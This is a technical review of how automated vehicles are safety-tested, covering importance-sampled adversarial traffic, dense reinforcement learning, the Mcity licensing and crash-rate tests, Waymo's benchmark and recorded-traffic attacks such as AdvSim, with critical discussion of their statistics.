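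In 2021, Feng and colleagues proved a general version of this result. The variance of the estimate can grow exponentially with the number of altered decisions, but decisions left at their natural probabilities don't contribute to that growth. They argued that altering a few decisions is enough because most crashes involve few vehicles. In 2018, about 91.5% of fatal injuries in American motor vehicle crashes occurred in crashes with one or two vehicles. Earlier forms of accelerated evaluation avoided the growth in variance by testing a single manoeuvre lasting a few seconds, whereas the Michigan method can test a car over miles of driving.

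The method starts from a naturalistic environment, where at every one-second step each simulated car can either change lanes to the left or right or take one of 31 accelerations from −4 to 2 m/s². The probability of each of these 33 options is the frequency with which drivers in two Michigan research programmes chose it at similar speeds and distances.

To select the attacker, the program gives each option of each nearby car a score called its *criticality*:

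criticality = natural probability of the manoeuvre × chance of a crash if the car makes it.

Impossible and harmless manoeuvres both score zero. The program adds up the scores for each car, and the car with the highest total becomes the attacker for that step if its total exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, every car drives naturally.

The chance of a crash depends on how the automated car would react, which testers can't work out in advance if the car is a black box. Feng and colleagues therefore planned the attacks using a *surrogate model*, a simple driver model that stands in for the system under test. It combined the Intelligent Driver Model with a randomised version of MOBIL. The real system still drives in the test itself, so a poor surrogate makes the attacks less useful but doesn't directly change which runs count as crashes.

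The attacker then draws its manoeuvre u from a mixture of natural and dangerous driving:

q(u) = ε × p(u) + (1 − ε) × criticality of u / total criticality.

In the cut-in example, the cut-in is the only dangerous option, so it has all the criticality. With ε = 0.9, its test probability is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.1. The natural share ε keeps every natural manoeuvre possible, as the condition for unbiasedness requires. It also limits the weights. Because q(u) is never less than ε × p(u), the ratio p(u) / q(u) is at most 1/ε at each step. With ε = 0.5, the limit is 2 for one step and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for ten steps.

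Feng and colleagues tested two simulated cars, one that followed simple driving rules and one trained by reinforcement learning. The program altered 6.5 manoeuvres per mile on average for the rule-based car and 5.4 for the trained one, less than 2% of the manoeuvres nearby. Each test covered 400 metres, and testing stopped once the confidence interval was within 30% of the estimated crash rate. The rule-based car needed 87,400 tests with attacks and 43.9 million without. The trained car needed 23,200 with attacks and 141 million without, about 6,000 times as many.

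These savings vary with the settings and by chance. Feng and colleagues repeated the series of tests on the trained car ten times for each of three values of ε. The car needed an average of 9,400 tests at ε = 0.1, 2,270 at 0.3 and 6,010 at 0.5. For the rule-based car, 0.5 was the best of the three values. Because a tester doesn't know the best value for a new vehicle in advance, Feng and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a compromise.

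### Why reinforcement learning stalls on rare crashes

The 2021 method calculates its attack probabilities from a hand-designed formula and a surrogate. Reinforcement learning could in principle find better probabilities. But in the natural traffic of the 2023 study, the automated car crashed only about once in 6.3 million tests, so almost every run would give the learning algorithm the same reward.

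Most of the decisions that training adjusts do not affect the outcome, even in a run that ends in a crash. If the nearest car is 100 metres away, the automated car is equally safe whether the other car accelerates or brakes slightly. Feng and colleagues call a state *uncritical* if every available action has the same expected outcome.

Uncritical states contribute nothing to training on average. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and v for the value that all the actions share. The average adjustment from that state is

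v × Σ ∇π(a | s) = v × ∇1 = 0,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. The sum is zero because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1, however the parameters change. In a limited sample, however, the adjustments don't cancel exactly, and what remains is noise. When more than 99% of states are uncritical, the noise can hide the few decisions that matter.

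*Dense reinforcement learning* removes the uncritical states from the training data and connects each critical state directly to the next one. In one simulated crash, a car cut in and made the automated car brake. A car behind changed lanes 2.8 seconds later, and the automated car crashed. The program skipped the 28 steps in between, so training could link the crash to the cut-in that led to it. Feng and colleagues proved that removing uncritical states leaves the average adjustment unchanged and doesn't increase its variance. If critical and uncritical steps are about equally noisy, which they consider reasonable early in training, the variance falls in proportion to the steps removed.

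To test this, two attackers were trained to control the eight nearest cars, with a reward of 20 for each crash and nothing otherwise. The only difference was that one trained on all the data and the other trained with the uncritical states removed. This removed 99.3% of the steps, including every step in 80.5% of the runs. The attacker trained on the remaining steps learned to cause more crashes, while the one trained on all the data never improved.

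In practice, the program can't identify the critical states exactly, so it uses a rough upper estimate of the chance of a crash within the next second. If this estimate is zero in a state where a choice matters, training omits that state. The proof therefore applies to the method only when the program identifies all the critical states.

### Training on the attacker's own data

An attacker rewarded for every crash would crash the car as often as possible, but testers who want a crash rate need crashes that give a precise estimate. The variance of one weighted test result is

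average of (W² × I) − (natural crash rate)²,

with the average taken over hostile tests. The natural rate is fixed, so the attacker should make the average of W² × I as small as possible. Crashes with large weights increase it most, and the remedy is to make those crashes more common in the test, which lowers their weights.

The obvious way to train such an attacker, which is to let it drive and penalise each recorded crash by its squared weight, can make a worse policy appear better. In the cut-in example, an attacker that cuts in with probability 0.1 causes a crash about once in 500 opportunities. If training happens to reduce this probability to 0.001, each crash has a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.001 and a penalty 10,000 times as large, but occurs only about once in 50,000 opportunities. Most batches of training data then contain no such crash and therefore no penalty, but a tester who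 used this policy would usually miss the crash and underestimate the crash rate.

This happened when Feng and colleagues trained the attacker on its own data. Its raw crash rate rose during training, which looked like progress, but the weighted estimate was lower than the true rate. They explain that such training can hide crashes that are difficult to evaluate. This is a serious fault in a safety test because it makes the car look safer than it is.

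Their solution was to collect the data with a separate policy that never changes. It attacks with a probability of 0.01 at each critical moment and otherwise drives naturally. The reward for a run that ends in a crash is

−(weight under the policy in training) × (weight under the data-collecting policy),

and other runs earn zero. In the example, an attack probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. If training lowers the attack probability to 0.001, the penalty rises to 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The crash still appears in the data as often as before, because the other policy is doing the driving, so training registers the larger penalty and raises the attack probability again.

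Feng and colleagues also proved that the best data-collecting policy visits a run in proportion to q*(x)² / q(x), where q* is the ideal attacker and q the one in training. It therefore most often visits the runs that the attacker in training visits too seldom, whereas an attacker that collects its own data would neglect them. The constant 0.01 is not ideal either, but it worked in all their experiments, and they report that values such as 0.05 and 0.1 would generally work too.

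In these crash-rate tests, the network only set the probability of an attack, a much smaller task than controlling eight cars. The criticality score still determined which car would attack and with what manoeuvre. The probability stayed between 0.001 and 0.999, so both attacking and holding back are always possible, but when it is 0.999, holding back has a weight of up to about 1,000.

### 190 million natural tests against 91,000

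The main simulation used 400-metre tests on a two-lane motorway. Testers needed 190 million tests with natural traffic to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, but an average of 91,000 with the trained attacker. That reduced the simulated distance from 76 million kilometres to about 36,000.

The raw crash rate was 0.00321 per test with the attacker and 0.000000158 in natural traffic. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common with the attacker, but the number of tests needed fell only by a factor of 2,100 because those crashes have unequal weights. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence takes (1.645 / 0.3)² ≈ 30 crashes of equal weight, which natural traffic produces in 190 million tests. With the attacker, the same precision takes 91,000 tests, which produce about 290 crashes, so each crash provides on average about a tenth as much information as a natural one.

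| Setting | Tests with natural traffic | Tests with the trained attacker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Two-lane motorway, 4 km | 29 million | 13,000 | 2,200 |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.91 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

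The 25-kilometre test is about as long as an average one-way American commute, and its result suggests that the weights stay manageable over a full trip. Feng and colleagues modelled the roundabout on a busy four-armed one in Germany. They also tested a second automated car on the motorway without retraining the attacker and still needed about 1,000 times fewer tests. Reusing the attacker avoids repeating the training simulation, which ran on 500 processor cores and is not included in the test counts.

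To check that the estimates were unbiased, the researchers compared the weighted results with natural traffic for each type of crash, the speed difference at impact and several measures of near misses. The results agreed within the precision of the tests. At the natural crash rate, however, the 234 million natural tests contain only about 37 crashes, divided among four types. The comparison can therefore confirm the total crash rate only to within about 27%, and it could miss a much larger error in one of the rarer crash types.

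### A real car among virtual traffic

Feng and colleagues then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, at two sites in Michigan. They used a 4-kilometre highway loop at the American Center for Mobility in Ypsilanti and the Mcity test track in Ann Arbor, which has city streets, junctions and roundabouts. All the surrounding traffic was virtual. The simulator received the real car's position by radio, moved the virtual cars in response, and sent their positions back with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. If the car drove into a virtual attacker, the test recorded a crash and nobody was hurt.

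The estimate reached the required precision after about 156 tests on the highway track and 117 at Mcity. By the arithmetic used above, an interval that narrow requires at least about 25 crashes on each track. The car must therefore have hit virtual vehicles in at least roughly a sixth of its highway runs and a fifth of its runs at Mcity.

These savings, by factors of more than 100,000, are much larger than those in simulation, mainly because Feng and colleagues simplified the traffic. They estimated that their full traffic models would still have required about 10,000 loops of the track, too many for a university team, so they replaced them with randomised versions of the Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL. The track results show that the equipment works and that the estimate converges with a real car in the loop, but the crash rates are for simplified traffic. In the announcement *Simulated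 terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing*, Michigan Engineering puts the saving in test miles at 99.99%, which is more than the 99.95% in the main motorway simulation and less than the saving on the tracks.

The tests also did not require the car to detect other vehicles with its own sensors, which is much of what makes driving hard for a machine. The simulator gave the car their positions directly, so a crash caused by overlooking a grey car in the rain could not occur. Feng and colleagues limit their claim to the car's behaviour and mention weather as a possible extension.

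### How an unbiased estimate can be wrong

Suppose that besides the 2 cut-in crashes per million tests, the automated car has 1 crash per million of another kind, in situations that the surrogate handles safely. The program calculates no danger in those situations, so it lets every car drive naturally. These crashes therefore occur at their natural rate, with a weight of 1, and the chance of seeing one in 10,000 tests is about 1%.

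So a tester will usually see only the 20 cut-in crashes and report 2 per million, when the true rate is 3. About one time in a hundred, the other crash also appears and adds 1/10,000, or 100 per million, so the tester reports 102 per million. The average of these results is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 102 = 3 per million, so the estimate is unbiased, but it is too low 99% of the time. The confidence interval doesn't account for the missing crash, because the tester calculates it from the crashes that occurred. With only 156 runs on a track, the chance of seeing such a crash would be even smaller.

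In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) produced this failure in an experiment. They applied the 2021 method to a simulated car that overtakes two others, but planned the attacks with a more cautious surrogate. The estimated crash rate did not converge to the natural one. The surrogate avoided some of the crashes that the car under test would have had, so the attacker rarely created the situations leading to them. The condition for unbiasedness can still hold in such a case, because natural sampling keeps every crash possible, but the missing crashes are too rare to appear in any practical number of tests.

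*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) compares direct estimates of the failure rate with a more cautious alternative, an upper bound. A neural network learns which conditions are dangerous, and the tester then widens the danger zone until it includes all the known failures and the space between them and ordinary conditions. The bound is guaranteed only under certain conditions, and Arief and colleagues prefer a direct estimate for comparing similar vehicles, since one car can have a higher upper bound than another without being more dangerous. For deciding whether a car is safe enough to release, it is better to overestimate the failure rate than to underestimate it.

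Even with a perfect attacker, the test results would reflect the errors of the traffic model. Feng and colleagues call a test unbiased if its average result matches that of their naturalistic environment, which is also a simulation. They built that environment in 2021 from records of motorway driving in daylight on dry roads at 20 to 40 metres per second. The records had 186 million data points, taken ten times a second. If each point is one reading from one car, that is about 350,000 miles at 30 metres per second. American drivers cover an average of 479,000 miles between highway crashes, so the data may well contain no crashes. The simulated crashes come from combining ordinary recorded manoeuvres, and the likelihood ratios do not test whether real crashes happen in the same way.

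The data included about 14,000 lane changes. A dangerous manoeuvre that drivers make once in 100,000 lane changes has only a 13% chance of appearing among them. If it doesn't appear, a model based on recorded frequencies gives it a probability of zero. The attacker will then never use it, and the weighted estimate will match the estimate from natural simulated traffic even though both omit the manoeuvre.

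The model also assumes that all drivers choose their manoeuvres independently at each step and complete a lane change in one second. Real drivers react to each other's signals and hesitations, and a slower lane change gives the car behind more time to respond. These simplifications could raise or lower the crash rate. Feng and colleagues found that speeds and distances in their simulation closely matched the recordings, but those statistics mostly reflect ordinary driving, so a large error in the rarest behaviour would hardly affect them.

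Traffic also varies between places and over time, so a rate that is correct for one city may be wrong for another. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in road tests, where two software versions may have driven in different conditions. Its method detects where the two datasets differ and uses importance sampling to correct the comparison. As before, weighting cannot replace missing data, so if one version never drove in snow, the method cannot show how that version would perform there.

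### Adapting the attack to the system under test

To correct for the cautious surrogate, Yang and colleagues used three surrogates with normal, aggressive and conservative driving styles. With equal shares, the estimates converged to the natural crash rate for all three automated cars they tested. The attack was then less specific to any one car, so they used early test results to adjust the shares. For a car identical to the normal surrogate, the program raised that surrogate's share to 95%, close to the correct 100%. To find differences between the car and the surrogates quickly, it concentrated on situations where the car's results were furthest from those the surrogates predicted.

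The adjusted mixture needed 22% to 38% fewer tests than equal shares. Finding the shares took 35,000 to 49,000 tests, far fewer than the 1.5 to 3.7 million needed for the estimate. Overall, testing was 43 to 46 times faster than with natural traffic. The 2023 study reported a much larger speedup of 2,100 times, but its scenarios were different, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The method fails if all three surrogates avoid a crash that the real car would have. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the surrogates must be diverse enough to cover the car's dangerous situations, but to know that in advance, a tester would already have to know a good deal about how the car fails.

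Testers can also use the results to improve the estimate after testing has finished. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) uses *control variates*, related quantities whose true averages the tester already knows. Suppose the true average of such a quantity is 2.0, but it averages 2.4 in one set of tests. If the crash estimate tends to rise and fall with it one for one, the tester can subtract the excess 0.4 from the estimate. The method constructs these quantities only from the critical moments and fits their influence by regression, separately for runs with different numbers of critical moments. An earlier version for overtaking, *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022), was more efficient than both natural traffic and the 2021 method in every comparison. Control variates reduce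 random error in the estimate, but they can't add a kind of crash that never occurred in the tests.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, update the failure predictor during testing. They train a neural network on a surrogate's failures, use it to choose dangerous starting situations for the real system, and retrain it at intervals on the results. If tests are too expensive to provide enough data for retraining, they adjust a mixture of existing predictors instead. A fixed share of the tests still starts from naturally sampled situations, so that the predictor's mistakes can't rule out any failure. They state that this covers all failure states with probability one, which is true if testing goes on forever. If half of the tests are sampled naturally, a failure state that the predictor has missed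 and that occurs once in ten million natural starts takes an average of 20 million tests to appear.

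## A driving test for automated vehicles at Mcity

In 2025, Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan combined two tests for automated vehicles. The Driver Licensing Test takes a car through 14 set scenarios, and the Driving Intelligence Test puts it in continuous traffic to estimate its crash rate. They used both because a regulator can't infer from a crash rate whether a car can handle a particular cut-in, or from set cut-ins how often it crashes. Both tests are meant for outside testers, so they treat the car as a black box.

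Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, the latest version of the open-source Autoware software, which they acknowledge may not drive as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's. They tested it mainly in a simulated copy of the Mcity track, in daytime and fair weather with a 30 mph speed limit. They gave it the true positions of all surrounding objects, so detection errors caused none of its failures.

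### How a cut-in becomes a graded case

The testers use the initial gap and relative speed that define each cut-in to calculate the gentlest braking that would avoid a collision. They compare this with how hard human drivers braked in 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a public collection of recorded traffic.

The table shows the five levels with invented examples, in which 80% of recorded drivers braked harder than 0.5 m/s², 10% harder than 2 m/s², 1% harder than 4 m/s² and none harder than 7 m/s². The required braking is again the closing speed squared, divided by twice the gap. This formula ignores reaction time.

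| Level | Recorded drivers who braked harder than the case requires | Example cut-in | Braking required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | More than 80% | 30 m gap, closing at 5 m/s | 0.4 m/s² |
| Low | 10% to 80% | 20 m gap, closing at 5 m/s | 0.6 m/s² |
| Medium | 1% to 10% | 10 m gap, closing at 7 m/s | 2.5 m/s² |
| High | Less than 1% | 10 m gap, closing at 10 m/s | 5 m/s² |
| Infeasible | None | 5 m gap, closing at 10 m/s | 10 m/s² |

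The testers discard the trivial and infeasible levels and choose cases from the other three, most densely from the high level.

The grading is based on how hard drivers braked, which may be well short of how hard they could have braked, since few will have needed full braking. The boundary between medium and high risk depends on about 117 of the 11,701 cut-ins, and the boundary of the infeasible level depends on the hardest braking in the collection. A larger collection would probably include harder braking, which would move some infeasible cases into the high-risk level. The grading is also based only on braking, although a car can sometimes avoid a crash by steering.

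The other car follows a fixed path, which makes the cases easy to repeat on a real track but means the licensing test isn't fully closed-loop.

### Six scenarios out of fourteen

The car drives each case three times. A collision in any run fails the case, and therefore the scenario and the whole test. There are 723 cases, so a car has to complete 2,169 runs without a collision to pass. A car with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision in each run would pass only about 11% of the time.

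A pass in a single scenario is weaker evidence. A scenario with 40 cases has 120 runs, and under the 3/n rule, 120 runs without a collision are still consistent with a collision chance of up to 2.5% per run.

Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. This figure appears in the 2025 paper's abstract and results table, although one sentence in the paper puts it at eight. Liu and colleagues published a revised assessment in October 2026, which renames the licensing test the Behavioral Competency Test and again reports six passes. The table compares the two sets of results.

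| Scenario | Failed cases, 2025 | Runs with a collision, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 14 of 46 | 0% |
| Following a car | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| Car in the next lane drifts over | 7 of 46 | 0% |
| Oncoming car drifts over | 51 of 51 | 71% |
| Another car turns left across the path | 21 of 57 | 56% |
| Turning left across traffic | 0 of 53 | 3% |
| Another car turns right into the path | 39 of 72 | 3% |
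| Turning right | 11 of 37 | 32% |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crossing | 26 of 33 | 79% |
| Pedestrian uses a crossing | 0 of 50 | 0% |
| Joining a roundabout | 0 of 40 | 7% |
| Another car joins the roundabout | 55 of 74 | 46% |
| Stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane | 0 of 84 | 0% |
| Traffic light | 0 of 40 | 0% |

The total stayed at six, but four verdicts changed. Autoware now passes the cut-in and the drifting car in the next lane, and fails the left turn across traffic and joining a roundabout. Changes in the number of cases explain at most part of this. The revised test has 36 cut-ins instead of 46 and 91 left turns instead of 53, but joining a roundabout has 40 cases in both versions, and Autoware went from no collisions to 8 in 120 runs. The individual cases, the software or the simulator must have changed too. A regulator who wanted to license cars this way would have to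 fix the set of cases, the software and the simulator in advance.

Autoware failed some easy cases. In one, graded low risk, a pedestrian stepped out 14.7 metres ahead. Autoware waited until it was very close, then braked at no more than 2.5 m/s² and hit the pedestrian. In another, a car turned left across Autoware's path, and Autoware needed to brake at more than 4.3 m/s². It started braking within a second but only reached 3 m/s².

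Counting only collisions favours overcautious cars, since a car that stops whenever anything comes near would pass most of these scenarios. The 2026 version therefore also grades behaviour from aggressive to ultra-conservative. In the six scenarios that Autoware passed, it was mostly too cautious. It overreacted to 81% of cut-ins and usually waited several seconds after a pedestrian had left the crossing. These grades don't affect whether a car passes, although needless braking endangers the car behind.

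### One crash every 330 miles

For the intelligence test, Autoware drove laps of the simulated Mcity, which has a main road, six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. Each lap ended when the car completed it or crashed. The testers ran about 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours of computing. The attacks and the weighting of crashes largely followed the Michigan team's 2021 method.

Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles (0.00301 crashes per mile), compared with about once every 330,000 miles (0.000003 per mile) for human drivers. Some of the simulated crashes were bumps at under 5 mph, which human drivers may not always report, but underreporting probably explains little of the thousandfold difference.

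The simulated drivers follow ordinary rules for keeping their distance and changing lanes, and these rules alone never produce a crash. So Liu and colleagues gave each driver a small chance of failing to notice a vehicle, traffic light or sign for a while. These lapses bring the simulated crash rate to 2.93 per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. The mix of crash types and locations was also close to Ann Arbor's.

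This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Liu and colleagues used the same Michigan records to set the chances of a lapse. The match shows that they tuned the simulator successfully, but to show that it predicts crashes, they would have to compare it with records they had not used for tuning, perhaps from another state. They also had no real data for checking the simulated traffic density or the waiting times at lights.

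The laps also exposed three faults that the set scenarios had not identified:

- **A car stuck in a roundabout.** When another car edged slightly into a small roundabout, Autoware planned a new path around it, hit an internal error and stopped for good. This happened only when the two cars were in particular relative positions. The testers reported it to the Autoware developers, who fixed it.
- **Refusing to yield.** When Autoware had right of way, it didn't slow for an aggressive driver approaching from a side road or roundabout entry. It reacted only once the other car was in its path, which led to several crashes.
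- **Ignoring other drivers' red lights.** While turning left on green, Autoware stopped in the middle of the junction for a car on the cross street, because it predicted that the car would drive through its red light. The Autoware manual already listed this limitation.

The second fault is the most debatable. Liu and colleagues accept that a car with right of way may reasonably keep going, but argue that it should be more careful when another driver shows no intention of stopping. The other driver might be at fault in all of these crashes under a rule for assigning responsibility. Passengers would still be safer if the car slowed down, but giving way to everyone would worsen the overcaution that Autoware already showed elsewhere.

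The first and third faults leave the car stopped in the road, where someone might drive into it. But the testers excluded laps in which the simulation or the car behaved abnormally, including laps where the car got stuck. The crash rate therefore leaves out any collisions that would have followed from the first fault.

### Robotic dummies and a Tesla

Liu and colleagues then tested two real cars at Mcity, mainly to show that the method works on a track. The first was a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software. The other road users were a dummy car and a dummy child, each carried on a robotic platform made by Humanetics. A car can drive over these low platforms without breaking them. A satellite positioning unit on the Tesla transmitted the car's position and speed so that the platform could set off at the right moment. The testers sent the Tesla no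 information, so unlike Autoware it had to detect the dummies with its own sensors.

The Tesla drove at 20 mph and faced five cases in which a car turned left across its path and five in which a child crossed the road outside a crosswalk. It passed all ten. If each case is an independent trial, its chance of failing a case could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

Autoware's results also show how little five cases can reveal. Autoware failed 21 of the 57 left-turn cases in simulation, but it would have had a 9% chance of passing five picked at random. The pedestrian cases are more informative, because Autoware passed only 7 of 33 and would have had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing five random ones. Tesla's software probably handles such pedestrians better than Autoware does, but the ten cases give no useful information about its crash rate.

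The second car was a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware among virtual traffic, much as in the earlier Michigan track tests. It crashed in several ways, as it had in simulation. In one test, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but still hit it. The testers again gave Autoware the other cars' positions directly, but the equipment at Mcity can also draw virtual cars into the Lincoln's camera images, which would test its perception too.

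*VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform at Tongji University in Shanghai that mixes more kinds of traffic. A real car can meet simulated traffic, mannequins, driverless vehicles with soft foam bodies, and vehicles driven remotely by people in simulators. When a safety driver takes over from the software, the platform can keep running the software in parallel to check whether it would have handled the situation. The platform also compares its results with real-world experiments and replaces virtual elements with physical ones in scenarios where the two differ.

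Its attackers adapt to the car. If the car copes well, the program makes them more aggressive, with sudden braking or repeated lane changes. This finds a car's limits quickly, but a better car faces harder attacks, so testers can't compare two cars by counting their crashes. The Mcity licensing test is less thorough at finding a car's limits but better for comparisons, because every car can face the same graded cases.

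### Do most crashes happen in ordinary conditions?

Liu and colleagues argue that testers should check routine driving as well as extreme cases. They cite Abdel-Aty and Ding's *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024) for the finding that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involve no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. In that paper's data, about 5% of crashes happened at roadworks or the scene of an earlier incident, and 1.8% involved inattention or poor driving, leaving about 93% with neither.

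The same calculation for human drivers leaves 79%, so most of their crashes are "ordinary" too, as expected when most driving takes place in ordinary conditions. If unusual conditions made up 1% of driving and 7% of crashes, each mile in them would be about seven times as dangerous as an ordinary mile. Abdel-Aty and Ding had no figures for how much driving took place in each condition, and they say that differences in exposure and vehicle numbers rule out a direct comparison of automated and human crashes. Nearly half of the 2,100 automated-vehicle crashes they studied involved driver-assistance systems, which leave a person in charge.

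A crash in ordinary conditions can still involve another driver behaving badly. The 1.8% seems to refer to how the automated car was driven, so a crash after a reckless cut-in on a dry, clear road could count as ordinary. In rear-end crashes between human-driven and highly automated cars, the human driver hit the automated car 79% of the time. The 90% figure is therefore a reasonable argument against testing only strange situations, but not against testing with aggressive drivers. Autoware's results are a better argument for testing routine skills, since it hit a pedestrian in a case the testers had graded low risk.

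Abdel-Aty and Ding's findings also suggest a gap in the Mcity tests. When they matched crashes by place and time, the odds of a crash having happened at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high for automated cars as for human drivers. They suggest that changing light may confuse the sensors. The Michigan tests of Autoware took place in daytime conditions and bypassed its sensors, so they could not have found such a weakness.

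### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo compares its cars with a more demanding model of human driving. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company tests new software before it drives without a human behind the wheel. In each scenario, another road user does something surprising and the Waymo car has to respond urgently. Most of the testing is in simulation, but it uses real or simulated sensor data, so perception errors can affect the result.

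The benchmark is a model of a driver who is sober, alert and already watching the conflict. Waymo's researchers fitted the model's response times and evasive manoeuvres to human data. In each scenario, they try braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and use whichever gives the best outcome. A real driver has to choose without knowing which is best. Kusano and colleagues point out that no human drives at this level, since everyone looks away from the road at times. When the model replaced the driver who had to respond in reconstructions of fatal crashes, it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%.

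Mcity uses human data to determine how hard a case is but always sets the pass mark at zero collisions, whereas Waymo bases the pass mark on a model of an attentive human driver. Waymo also scores groups of similar scenarios, such as conflicts with cyclists, rather than each scenario. If the model would crash in 8 of 100 scenarios in a group and the Waymo car crashes in 6 others, the car does better on collisions, even though the model would have avoided those six crashes. At Mcity, the car would fail for any one of them. Kusano and colleagues defend scoring by group because no system can beat the model in every variation, and they use narrow groups so that good results in one kind of conflict can't hide bad results in another.

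Waymo's benchmark is better for deciding what to expect of a car in an emergency, because it allows for crashes that even an attentive driver could not avoid. The Mcity grading only approximates this allowance, by discarding cases that need harder braking than any in the recordings. But Waymo runs its test itself, and Liu and colleagues complain that outsiders have little access to the details of such company tests. Waymo's test also doesn't give a crash rate, because its scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur on the road.

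### An average human as the baseline

In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to estimate a crash rate from just 118 cases. They start from an American study that recorded 33 million miles of volunteers' everyday driving. Filtering leaves 55,920 segments of normal driving and 90 of crashes, each 15 seconds long. They describe each segment with 48 numbers, such as minimum speed and distance to the nearest vehicle. Their program then selects 118 segments that include the rarest situations and weights each one so that together they resemble the whole collection.

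The crash rate of a tested system is

Γ × Σ λⱼIⱼ / Σ λⱼDⱼ,

where λⱼ is the weight of case j, Dⱼ is the distance driven in it, and Iⱼ is 1 if the system crashes and 0 if it doesn't. (The paper at first defines Iⱼ the other way round, but the formula only works this way.) Γ corrects for the fact that crashes are far more common in the collection than on the road. Dividing the result by the human rate of 2.7 crashes per million miles gives what Qian and colleagues call the *scaling risk*. A score of 2 means that the system is twice as dangerous as an average driver.

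The researchers used an imaginary system in their two demonstrations, not a real automated car. In each, the system fails 5 of the 118 cases. It scores 0.0001 when those five cases are rare and 13.9 when they are common.

Even the second score seems far too low. Three of the five cases have weights above 0.02, so if the weights are shares of the collection, these three stand for more than 6% of it, nearly all ordinary driving. A car that crashed in 6% of ordinary 15-second segments would crash about every four minutes, but a score of 13.9 implies one crash in about 26,000 miles. The reason appears to be that Γ, which is appropriate for the recorded crashes, also reduces the effect of failures in ordinary driving.

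Qian and colleagues checked the method by treating the recorded drivers as the system under test, which should give a score of 1. They got 1.176, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.441 to 3.138. The interval includes 1, but it is so wide that the method could not reliably distinguish an average driver from one who crashed twice as often. The human crash rate is also probably too low, because the crash count excludes single-vehicle crashes and the filtering may have removed others, while the denominator is still all 33 million miles.

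A baseline of this kind would still help with a problem with records from public roads. In Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles*, Feng Guo, one of the researchers, explains that companies usually start in places where driving is relatively safe. He argues that a fair comparison would put automated cars in the same situations that ordinary drivers face. The recorded segments could provide those situations, but testers would first have to rebuild them on a track or in a simulator and decide how the other recorded drivers should react when the automated car does something the original driver did not.

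## Recorded traffic altered to cause collisions

A recording of real traffic gives testers real streets and real drivers, but hardly ever a crash. They can supply the danger themselves by changing the path of a vehicle near the automated car and running the scene again. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, give the general form of the problem. Let τ be the vehicle's recorded path and δ a change to it. The tester looks for the δ that

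maximises J(δ), provided that τ + δ is a valid path,

where J is a score for how badly the system under test copes. Methods differ mainly in which paths they count as valid and in whether the altered vehicle can still respond once the run has started.

### How AdvSim alters a drive

*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) attacked complete driving systems, including the part that detects other road users. It started with 5,000 recordings of 25 seconds each from several North American cities. From each recording, a program picked the six seconds in which the largest share of the car's possible manoeuvres would have ended in a collision. This left 409 scenes for testing and 3,953 for training.

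In each scene, the program generates 200,000 random paths for the vehicle closest to the automated car. It discards any path that leaves the road, hits another road user or collides with the automated car on the route its human driver originally took. If fewer than about 100 paths remain, the program tries the next closest vehicle.

The human driver's route stays clear, so every altered scene has at least one safe way through and is therefore feasible. This guarantee is useful but weak, because the human driver chose that route without the altered vehicle in view, and a sensible driver who saw it coming might have done something else.

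The paths also have to obey physical limits. The vehicle can speed up or brake at no more than 2 m/s², which rules out slamming on the brakes, although real drivers do this. Its sideways acceleration can't exceed 3 m/s², so at 15 m/s it can't take a bend with a radius under 15²/3 = 75 metres. The program can also move the vehicle's starting position by several metres and turn the vehicle by up to 45 degrees.

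Moving a recorded vehicle changes what the automated car can see. The tested systems rely on LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and the recording still contains the laser points from the vehicle's old position. A simulator deletes those points and fills the gap with background. It then adds points for the vehicle in its new position and deletes the points from anything the vehicle now hides. The attack can therefore work by blocking the car's view. In one altered scene, a system hit two hidden pedestrians at a crossroads. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) does the equivalent for cameras, using a model to generate street images that match the altered traffic.

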